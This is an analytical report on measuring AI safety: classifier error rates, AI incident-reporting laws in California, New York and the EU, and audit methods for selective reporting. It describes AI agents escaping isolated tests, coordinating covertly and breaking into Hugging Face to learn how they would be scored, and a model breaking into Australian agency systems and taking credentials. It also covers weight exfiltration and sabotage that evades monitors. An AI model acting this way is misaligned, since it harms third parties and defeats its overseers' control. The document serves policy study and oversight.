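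The 0.38-point figure and the paper's best-known result come from different versions of the system, though readers could easily assume they describe the same one. In the best-known result, testers spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat it on most forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then reduced false positives, measured the 0.38 points on the improved version, and checked that version's resistance to jailbreaks with automated tests.

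The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares four designs:

- separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer, as in the earlier system
- one classifier that reads the request and answer together
- two such classifiers in sequence
- a cheap probe of the model's internal activity, followed by a more thorough check of whatever the probe flags

Anthropic chose a two-stage design for its products and measured a refusal rate of 0.05% of live traffic in the first week of use. The two stages help keep this rate low. If a probe sends 5% of harmless traffic to the second stage, which refuses 1% of that, the system refuses 0.05% of harmless traffic.

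The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is probably a real improvement, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 0.38% is an increase in the refusal rate over the same model without classifiers, in a sample of conversations from two types of account. The 0.05% is the refusal rate on all production traffic. A rate from the first week may also change as people learn which questions the system refuses and stop asking them.

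Neither figure is exactly a false-positive rate, because some of the refused requests may have been dangerous. This makes little difference in ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, so a refusal rate of 0.05% means a false-positive rate of at most about 0.05%. Precision could still be low. In the example of a million conversations, a 0.05% rate would produce 500 refusals. Even if they included all 100 dangerous conversations, four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

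### Moving the threshold

A company can lower its false-positive rate by raising the score at which its classifier flags a conversation, without improving the classifier. The table shows what might happen in the same example.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 1% | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
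| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |

Raising the threshold from low to medium avoids about 9,000 wrong flags but misses 8 more dangerous conversations, or roughly 1,100 wrong flags avoided per additional miss. Raising it from medium to high avoids only 30 wrong flags per additional miss. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on what the company does with a flag. It might accept thousands of wrong flags if each one only showed a user a hotline number, but not if each one locked someone's account.

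If a regulator penalised any company whose false-positive rate exceeded 0.05%, a company using the medium threshold would fail. The easiest way to pass would be to switch to the high threshold. This would cut its reported rate by 90%, but it would miss 40 dangerous conversations instead of 10.

To prevent this, a regulator should ask for both recall and the false-positive rate, measured on the same version of the classifier at the threshold the company uses. It could also ask for both rates at several thresholds, which would show whether a lower false-positive rate came from a better classifier or a higher threshold. A company that has already scored a test set can calculate these rates in minutes.

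The same problem arises when a chatbot predicts whether a user is under 18. Suppose a service has 9 million adult users and 1 million minors.

| Setting | Adults treated as minors | Minors treated as adults | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% (450,000) | 10% (100,000) | 5.5% |
| Lenient | 1% (90,000) | 30% (300,000) | 3.9% |

The lenient setting has the lower overall error rate, but it gives three times as many children the adult version. OpenAI said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would use the under-18 version when it was unsure of someone's age, which is the cautious choice, and that adults could prove their age to get the adult version back. The announcement gave no error rates. If OpenAI estimated its errors from the number of adults who proved their age, it would undercount them, as with appeals, because some adults would accept the restrictions rather than hand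 over an identity document.

### Groups that an average hides

False positives affect some users more than others, and an overall rate doesn't show the difference. Suppose 2,000 of a million harmless conversations come from biology researchers, and a classifier for biological weapons refuses 10% of theirs and 0.03% of everyone else's. It refuses about 200 conversations with researchers and 300 with other people, so its overall false-positive rate is only 0.05%, but it is more than 300 times as likely to refuse a researcher as anyone else.

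A random sample of ordinary traffic will rarely reveal how often a classifier wrongly refuses researchers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, only about 10 would come from researchers, and the classifier would refuse one of them on average. A company could instead test the classifier on harmless questions from the fields it is most likely to disrupt, such as virology or computer security, and report the rate for each field.

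The false-positive rate per conversation understates how often heavy users are wrongly flagged. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations in a year has about a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because someone who triggers the classifier once is likely to ask about the same subject again. Refusals will therefore be spread unevenly, with some people seeing one every week and others never seeing any.

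Language can matter as well. Google published the accuracy of automated moderation on Maps for each of 26 European languages, with margins of error.

| Language | Accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 94% | 88–97% |
| English | 93% | 87–96% |
| Irish | 76% | 69–83% |
| Maltese | 72% | 64–79% |
| All decisions | 88% | 81–92% |

The ranges for Greek and Maltese are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The software made mistakes on 28% of Maltese contributions, more than twice the overall rate. Google treats its human reviewers' judgements as correct, but those judgements may be least reliable in the smallest languages. Google listed no Maltese-speaking moderators for Maps in the same report, although it says reviewers sometimes use translation tools.

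The EU requires very large platforms to report accuracy by language, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI may not have to comply. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that its new moderation model had improved in 98% of the languages it tested. But a model can improve in a language and still wrongly flag speakers of that language far more often than it wrongly flags English speakers.

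## Incident tallies

California's first yearly summary of serious AI incidents is due on 1 January 2027, but it will probably leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law mostly counts incidents that injure people, and no injuries from the break-in have been reported. An incident tally depends on whether the company notices incidents and on how they are defined. The definition matters at least as much as it does for a classifier's error rate.

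### Definitions in California, New York and the EU

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
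- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, requires no actual harm. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

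New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but sets a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act has a broader list of harms. OpenAI has also signed the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Same | The Code treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach |
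| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Only if it leads to a listed harm |
| Smallest harm that counts | One bodily injury, for theft or loss of control | Same | Serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deceiving the developer | Counts without harm, if it shows increased catastrophic risk | Same | Not listed |
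| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | No separate deadline |

Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and staff delete the copy an hour later. In California and New York, the developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer and the deception showed an increased catastrophic risk. Signatories to the Code have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying out its own weights. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, so a company could argue that it has nothing to report unless one of the listed harms follows.

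All three sets of rules therefore leave out most near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Under the Code, a company provides data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident it is already reporting.

California could have had a wider definition. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that amendments added the condition about death or bodily injury. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any loss of control or theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

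### California's confidential reports

Cal OES, the state's emergency office, must use its incident form to ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require Cal OES to ask how the company found out, how long the incident went unnoticed, or how many copies of the model took part, although the office could probably add those questions.

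The public can't obtain these reports because Section 22757.13, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts them from California's public-records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public will have to rely on a yearly summary of anonymised totals. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists a summary for every January with no end date.

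Confidentiality can keep a description of how a model escaped from someone who could use it to reproduce the escape, and companies may write more candidly if competitors and journalists can't read their reports. But only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous description refers to. To prevent this, Cal OES may publish little more than a total.

That total will be hard to interpret even if every company complies. If developers have three reportable incidents a year on average, and the incidents are independent, there is about a 5% chance of a year with none and an 8% chance of a year with six or more, so a rise from two to five could easily be due to chance.

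The summary will also count incidents by the date Cal OES reviews them. An incident from November 2026 that the office reviews in February 2027 will appear in the January 2028 summary. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but can choose which reports from the public to review, so the total will depend partly on its staffing.

A change in federal rules could also reduce the total. SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if Cal OES has designated it as equivalent or stricter, and the federal standard needn't require reports to California. New York has a similar option, but developers who use it must send the state copies of their federal reports. If every developer switched to a designated federal standard, California's total could fall to zero without any improvement in safety.

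In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about them. Each year, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't require the department to reconsider the definition of "critical safety incident", which probably has the greatest effect on the tally.

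### Counting the break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in began in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had many agents (running copies of a model that can take actions on a computer) working in environments that were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

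According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the agents were copies of two models, so someone could describe the same event as one break-in, two escaped models, 700 attackers or 1,200 agents that evaded their isolation. Counts under the laws are much lower.

| Rules | Likely count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | No reported death or injury, and the state considered the event below its reporting threshold |
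| New York RAISE Act | None | The act takes effect in January 2027, and its definitions match California's |
| EU AI Act alone | Probably none | No listed harm, unless the agents' access to data breached fundamental-rights law |
| EU Code of Practice | At most one | The Code names cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports California's position, which is reasonable for three of the four kinds of incident, but the deception clause is less clear. An agent that is supposed to be isolated but secretly coordinates with hundreds of others is arguably using deception to get around its developer's controls. The exclusion for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

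A developer could reply that posting on a message board isn't a "deceptive technique", or that cheating on a test doesn't demonstrate an increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both arguments seem plausible. Since the developer is normally the first to decide whether an event qualifies, an ambiguous clause will tend to produce fewer reports.

Even if the deception clause applied, the law wouldn't produce a count of 700. SB 53 requires a report on an incident "pertaining to one or more" frontier models, so a single report could cover both models and all of their copies. The EU's Code also lets companies combine similar incidents in one report if they occur close together. These rules avoid hundreds of nearly identical forms, but an attack by 700 agents could add no more to a tally than an attack by one. A regulator would need the number of agents, the number of victims and the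 duration to tell the two attacks apart.

The unit of counting can also affect penalties. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The penalty for the break-in would be $2,500 per defendant if a court counted it as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted one violation for each of the 700 agents.

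### The delay between an event and its disclosure

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government agencies without permission during training. OpenAI apologised in September and admitted it should have warned the agencies earlier, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

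The most serious case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked a test model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figures, it broke into a statistics service, ran commands, took internal files and login credentials, and left files of its own. OpenAI said no agency lost records about individual patients or crimes.

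| Event | Date | Approximate days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Models access the agencies' sites | June | – |
| OpenAI discovers the activity | Mid-August | 0 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia and Victoria's health department | 10 September | 26 |
| OpenAI tells New South Wales's crime statistics bureau | 18 September | 34 |
| OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 24 September | 40 |

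If the event had qualified as an incident, California's 15-day deadline would have expired around the end of August. New York's 72-hour deadline, had the act been in force, would have expired within a few days of the discovery. But a company could meet either deadline and still report six to eleven weeks after the event, because the time before discovery doesn't count. Neither law would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian agencies.

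OpenAI found the activity only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to review old training runs. Without that review, its records would have shown no incident in Australia, much as hospitals' own systems missed about half of the patient harm that federal reviewers found. The review also made the company's record look worse by uncovering more incidents and a long delay. A regulator that judged companies by their average delay would discourage them from searching old logs.

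To avoid this, a regulator could ask for three dates for each incident: when it began, when the company discovered it and when the company told those affected. It should judge the company mainly on how long it took to tell those affected after discovering the incident. A long delay before discovery still matters, but it may reflect either weak monitoring or a thorough search for old cases, so the regulator also needs to know how the company discovered the incident.

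The number of incidents is again debatable. Stanciuc describes different conduct at each agency. At the crime statistics bureau, a model used login credentials embedded in a public map to retrieve system settings and logs. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls, but the data they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI could reasonably count four incidents (one per agency), three (if it excluded the Institute case as only an attempt) or one (if it treated the whole episode as a single incident).

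### Crash reports for automated vehicles

US regulators have dealt with similar problems for several years in crash reports for automated vehicles. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order requiring companies to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving vehicles, such as robotaxis, and cars with driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't leave out a crash because the software switched itself off just before the collision.

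NHTSA loosened the order in 2025.

| | Original order | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, with an update after ten days | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crash in which a car needs towing but no other reporting condition applies | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of a self-driving vehicle | Monthly report for any property damage | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 |

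The new rules spare companies some paperwork on minor crashes, but they also reduce the tally even if the roads are no safer. Analysts can partly correct for this by applying the 2025 definition to crashes from 2024, because the older reports record details such as whether an airbag opened. If California ever changes its definition of an AI incident, it will be able to make the same correction only if its reports contain enough detail.

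The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drove. Suppose one robotaxi company has 50 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million. The second company reports fewer crashes, but its vehicles crash five times as often per mile. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. For most driver-assistance systems, the public has no comparable figure.

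In the first data release, companies reported 392 driver-assistance crashes between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, of which 273 involved Teslas. NHTSA cautioned against comparing manufacturers by these counts. Tesla had many cars on the road using the system, and those cars transmit data that can alert the company to a crash. Some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers' complaints. Tesla's high total may therefore have reflected heavier use, better detection, worse safety or some combination of these.

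The descriptions in the reports could help settle this, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold them as confidential business information. Tesla routinely did so for years. Readers could see that a crash had occurred, and often how severe the injuries were, but not what the software had done.

A crash report can also be incomplete without making the tally wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The crash count was still correct, but Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which revealed the most serious flaw in the software.

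Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 as a criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $112,500 to a California regulator. These sums were small for a company in which General Motors had invested billions of dollars. The suspension of its driverless permits in California cost it far more. That suggests a regulator with power over a company's licence can deter misleading reports better than one that can only impose fines. The regulators could also learn what happened from a pedestrian, other witnesses and the vehicle's video, but they often won't have such evidence for AI incidents.

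Late reports also make the most recent months look safer than they were. If an agency publishes a total in January while a fifth of the previous year's reports are still missing, readers may see a 20% improvement that disappears when those reports arrive. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

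### Why a low tally is ambiguous

A company's incident tally is the product of three quantities. Suppose its agents escape their controls *N* times in a year, it detects a share *d* of those escapes, and a share *q* of the detected escapes meet the legal definition. Then

$$\text{reported incidents} = N \times d \times q$$

The table shows three hypothetical companies that report the same number.

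| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Share detected | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of detected escapes that meet the definition | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| **Incidents reported** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

Company A is the safest of the three. Company B has poor monitoring and doesn't know about 36 of its escapes. Company C knows about all 40 of its escapes but needs to report only four, perhaps because the other 36 injured nobody. A regulator could learn about C's other escapes by asking a broader question, but to learn about B's, it would first have to make B improve its monitoring. Outsiders could also sample C's internal records for events it left out.

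Some evidence suggests that companies know of many more incidents than they must report. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most or all of these incidents were probably not reportable, given SB 53's injury requirement. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. That last claim has some support, since Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's.

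OpenAI has asked California to change the definition of a serious incident and to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposed amendment would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses, and the rule would probably cover both the Hugging Face incident and the Medicare break-in. But the proposal focuses on third parties, so it might not cover an agent that broke into its own developer's systems.

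OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it passed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who suggested that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to afford the monitoring. That may be part of OpenAI's motive, but it isn't an argument against the amendment, because a definition that includes near misses won't produce many reports unless developers have to monitor for them.

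If the amendment passed, reported incidents would probably rise sharply in the first year. Because both *d* and *q* would have gone up, legislators could infer little about *N* from the rise. A count of monitored agents, or of the hours they worked, would at least provide a denominator, like the mileage missing from the crash data. It would be imperfect, because an hour spent summarising documents carries less risk than an hour spent testing cyberattacks.

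### Near-miss reports in aviation

Aviation safety specialists treat a large number of near-miss reports as a good sign. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding of the approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

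The US created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send it roughly 100,000 reports of mistakes and hazards a year. NASA runs the system, so the reports don't go directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish the people who write them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, then share what they learn with airlines, manufacturers and the FAA.

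People who report their own mistakes also get limited protection from punishment. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, although it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

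Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than accidents. An airline might go decades without a fatal crash, but its pilots may report the same confusing instruction 30 times in a year. If those reports suddenly stop, a safety manager has to consider whether the problem has gone away or pilots have become afraid to report it.

The number of reports still doesn't measure how often near misses occur. The system warns users that reporting is voluntary and that some people are more likely to report than others. A count of 30 means that people reported the problem at least 30 times, but the true number of near misses could be 50 or 5,000. An increase is therefore a good sign about people's willingness to report, but safety may have improved or worsened. AI regulators who adopted this model would have to accept the same limitation and avoid ranking companies by their near-miss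 counts.

### Protection and accountability

SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, but it doesn't protect a company from punishment for what it reports. Cal OES can pass a report to other government bodies, and the Attorney General can enforce the law. A developer that volunteers a near miss may therefore be giving the state evidence for a future lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not require, and California sued it four months later. Other companies may conclude that not reporting is safer, even though the lawsuit also concerns OpenAI's alleged deception and lack of cooperation.

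The case against protection is that if a company could avoid penalties for any incident it reported promptly, it might find it cheaper to keep having incidents than to prevent them. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually on board the aircraft and had every reason to avoid a crash, whereas an AI company may profit from taking risks that mainly endanger others, such as Hugging Face or an Australian health agency. Keeping the reports confidential would further weaken the company's incentive to prevent incidents, because customers and victims couldn't apply pressure either.

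This is a strong argument against protecting companies from the consequences of actual harm, but aviation doesn't offer that protection. Airlines and pilots must report accidents to a separate federal investigator, and the FAA can use evidence from its own inquiries even when someone has sent NASA a report about the same event. A similar rule for AI could prevent regulators from using a near-miss report as evidence for a penalty if the report was prompt and complete. Regulators could still punish the conduct if they learned about it another way. A company would lose the protection if it hid details, as Cruise did, or let the same failure happen again after promising to fix it.

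Under such a rule, regulators would sometimes know about reckless behaviour but have trouble proving it without using the report. Without protection, though, they might never hear about many of these cases, so they would have little to punish. A narrow protection for near misses seems worth trying if it excludes events that injured someone or exposed another organisation's data. Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the one at Medicare would qualify.

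Individuals who report incidents will also be harder to protect at AI companies than in aviation, where NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. If an engineer reported that 700 agents had escaped from a test, the regulator would know immediately which company was involved, and the company could probably identify the engineer.

### A proposal for confidential industry totals

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies count "AI subversion incidents", in which an AI system tries to undermine real AI research and development work, for example by sabotaging an experiment, putting a hidden weakness into software or manipulating evaluation results. The tally would include near misses, where the attempt failed. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for this and several other measures, potentially publishing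 only industry-wide totals.

For each incident, a company would record:

- what the system tried to do, and when
- the task, the model and how independently it was working
- how the company detected the attempt
- the damage it caused, or could have caused if it had succeeded
- why it happened, including whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions

These details would fix several of the weaknesses in SB 53's form. A regulator could tell minor failures from serious ones and see whether companies found incidents through routine monitoring or by luck.

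Chan and colleagues acknowledge two main problems. Companies may disagree about what counts as subversion, because a model that deletes the wrong file may be disobedient or merely incompetent, and its written reasoning may not show which. AI systems may also try to avoid detection, so the reported number could be far below the true one. Crash reporting has no real equivalent of this second problem, because cars don't try to avoid detection.

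The same proposal would also have companies test their monitoring by instructing an AI system to attempt sabotage in a controlled copy of their working environment and recording how often the monitoring caught it. If it caught 60% of these attempts and the company reported 12 real incidents, a rough estimate of the true number would be 20. The estimate would be too low if real attempts were better hidden than the staged ones, which seems likely for the incidents that matter most.

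Publishing only industry totals would make companies more willing to take part, but it could also let one company dominate the result. Suppose four developers report two incidents each and a fifth, with much better monitoring, reports 42, for a total of 50. If the fifth company cuts its monitoring and detects half as many the next year, the total falls to 29, and the public sees what looks like a 42% improvement. The government would need each company's figures to spot this, and it should publish the amount of monitoring alongside the total.

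The proposed definition would also leave gaps. It would probably include the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents interfered with an evaluation by trying to learn how OpenAI would score them. It might exclude the Medicare break-in, where the model seems to have been trying to answer the question OpenAI had asked. A tally limited to subversion could therefore miss a model that harmed outsiders while doing its assigned task, so regulators would also have to count unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

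## Audit methods that expose selective reporting

A regulator can't tell whether a company that reports four incidents had only four unless it has some evidence the company didn't select. It can get that evidence by having someone else decide, for example, how to define an incident or which records to check. Each audit method misses some distortions, so a regulator will probably need several.

### Definitions fixed in advance

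The simplest method stops a company from choosing a definition after it has seen the results.

1. Before the reporting period begins, the company files a definition of each metric with the regulator, including the unit of counting, the threshold and any exclusions.
2. At the end of the period, the company calculates the figure under that definition.
3. If the company changes the definition, it recomputes its earlier figures from stored records and publishes both series.

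Suppose a company narrows its definition of an incident in 2028.

| | 2027 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 200 | 230 | +15% |
| New definition | 110 | 130 | +18% |

Without the recomputed figures, readers would compare 200 with 130 and see a 35% improvement, although incidents rose under both definitions.

A company can raise a reported metric by several points by choosing the most favorable of several reasonable definitions. Suppose it can calculate its recall in five defensible ways, and the results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of four points. Publishing the highest result overstates recall by about 4.7 points on average. When Burnat and Davidson simulated a company that did this, the average exaggeration was 4.5 points.

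A company can recompute old figures only if it kept detailed enough records. Keeping a definition constant also doesn't correct its flaws. California wrote its definition of a critical safety incident into law, but the definition seems to exclude the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Random samples from sealed logs

A regulator can catch a company that leaves events out of its total if the regulator chooses which records to check and nobody can alter them first.

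1. The company logs every flag, notice, referral and alert as it happens. Each day it runs the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and sends the string to the regulator. The string doesn't reveal what the log contains, but if anyone later changes an entry, the log will no longer match it.
2. After the company has filed its yearly figures, the regulator draws random entries.
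3. An auditor decides whether the company should have counted each one, then checks whether it did.

If the company omitted a share *q* of the events it should have reported, the chance that *n* random records from a complete list of those events include at least one omission is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

When the omission rate *q* is 0.05 and the sample size *n* is 60, the probability of finding at least one omission is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Solving for *n* gives the sample size needed for 95% confidence at other omission rates.

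| Share of reportable events omitted | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These samples are small because every record on the list is a reportable event. If the auditor drew from all conversations instead, and only one in 10,000 was reportable, a company that omitted 5% of those would have omitted one conversation in 200,000. The auditor would then need about 600,000 records for the same confidence.

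The auditor therefore needs a shorter list that somebody compiled for another purpose, such as users' complaints, security staff's work tickets or police files. The company's list of reported events won't work, because a sample from it will never include an event the company left out.

One missing record proves that the total is incomplete, but not by how much. If three of 60 records are missing, the best estimate of the missing share is 5%, but the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. A seal on the log shows only that nobody changed it afterwards, so it can't reveal events that the company's software never recorded.

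### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, an auditor places known cases in the live system and follows what happens to them.

1. The auditor opens ordinary-looking accounts and holds scripted conversations, some dangerous and some harmless.
2. For each conversation, the auditor notes whether the chatbot showed a hotline notice, refused or did nothing.
3. After the company files its figures, the auditor asks for the underlying list and looks for the seeded cases.
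4. The company subtracts the seeded cases from its published total.

Planting test conversations separates failures to detect a case from failures to count it. Suppose an auditor plants 100 conversations in which the user appears suicidal. The chatbot shows a notice in 80 of them, but the company's list includes only 60 of those notices. The chatbot therefore detects about 80% of cases like these, give or take eight points, and the company counts about three-quarters of the notices it issues. If the company reported 9,000 notices, the true number is probably nearer 12,000.

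A seeded test can expose many failures that a count leaves out. In 2015, news outlets reported that undercover US government testers had got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. No one could have worked out that failure rate from the number of guns screeners confiscate each year.

The main danger is that the company recognises the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected laboratory conditions and cut pollution only then. An auditor can make the tests harder to recognise by using accounts with months of normal activity and spreading the tests over the year. Seeded cases also cover only the situations auditors think of.

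Some test cases are too risky to seed realistically. A convincing threat of violence could send armed officers to somebody's door, so the auditor would have to warn the police first. Nobody should upload real abuse images as a test. A company could instead add the digital fingerprint of a harmless picture to its scanner's database. Uploading that picture would test whether the company counts and reports a match, but not whether the scanner recognises new abuse material.

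### A second, independent detector

An auditor can estimate how many cases a classifier misses with the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

1. Two detectors, A and B, search the same conversations independently.
2. People read everything that either one flags and keep only the true cases.
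3. The auditor counts the cases that both detectors found.

Suppose A finds 80 true cases, B finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists.

| | B finds | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| A misses | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

B's 50 cases serve as a test set for A. A found 40 of them, so its recall is about 80%. If A's 80 cases are 80% of the total, the total is about 100.

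$$\text{recall of A} \approx \frac{40}{50} = 80\% \qquad\qquad \text{total cases} \approx \frac{80\times 50}{40} = 100$$

With only 50 cases from B, chance alone could put A's true recall anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

The estimate also assumes that A is as likely to find a case B missed as one B found. This is often false, because some cases are hard for any detector to find. Suppose there are really 200 cases, half blatant and half subtle.

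| | Cases | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 100 |
| Subtle | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 100 |
| Combined | 200 | 120 | 100 | 78 | 154 |

An auditor using the combined row would estimate A's recall at 78%, when it is really 60%. Estimating the two groups separately removes the bias here, but the estimate for the subtle group depends on an overlap of only six cases. If neither detector can find any cases of a certain kind, such as threats in coded slang, no calculation from their results will show how many they missed.

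A second classifier that the company trained on the same examples is therefore a poor choice for B. OpenAI's checks on prompts and on answers, for instance, seem to miss mostly the same cases. Users' complaints or a hospital's records would probably miss different ones. If B instead targets mainly cases that A isn't designed to catch, the overlap will be too small and A will look worse than it is.

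### Matching against outside records

When a company sends reports to an outside body, an auditor can compare the company's records with the recipient's if each report carries a reference number that both keep. Suppose a company claims 200 police referrals, the police have records of 170, and 160 appear on both lists. The 40 that only the company lists may be duplicates, reports it never sent, or reports the police lost. The 10 that only the police list may be omissions, or referrals that the company counted in a different period. The auditor can then investigate these 50 discrepancies instead of rereading every referral.

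How well this works depends on who receives the reports.

| Recipient | What matching could verify | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Number of reports, files per report, later retractions | Matching doesn't show whether a report was correct |
| Police | Referrals received, and whether they contained enough information to act on | Many separate forces, and some reports pass through another country's police |
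| Crisis hotlines | How many people arrived through a chatbot | Callers rarely say where they found the number |

The records of NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child-abuse reports, are the easiest to check company figures against because all the reports go to one place. But in 2025 they would have matched Amazon's million reports almost perfectly, even though nearly all of those reports were false positives. Matching confirms only that a report exists, so someone still has to check a sample for accuracy.

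Hotlines could give each chatbot its own web link or text-message keyword and count how many people use it. If a chatbot issued 40,000 notices and 300 people arrived through its link, the state would learn something about how well the notices work, although the count would miss some people who dialed the number instead.

None of these comparisons can reveal a case that the company never reported to anyone. To find one, the auditor has to start from an outside record, such as a police list of attackers.

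### Medicare's checks on hospitals

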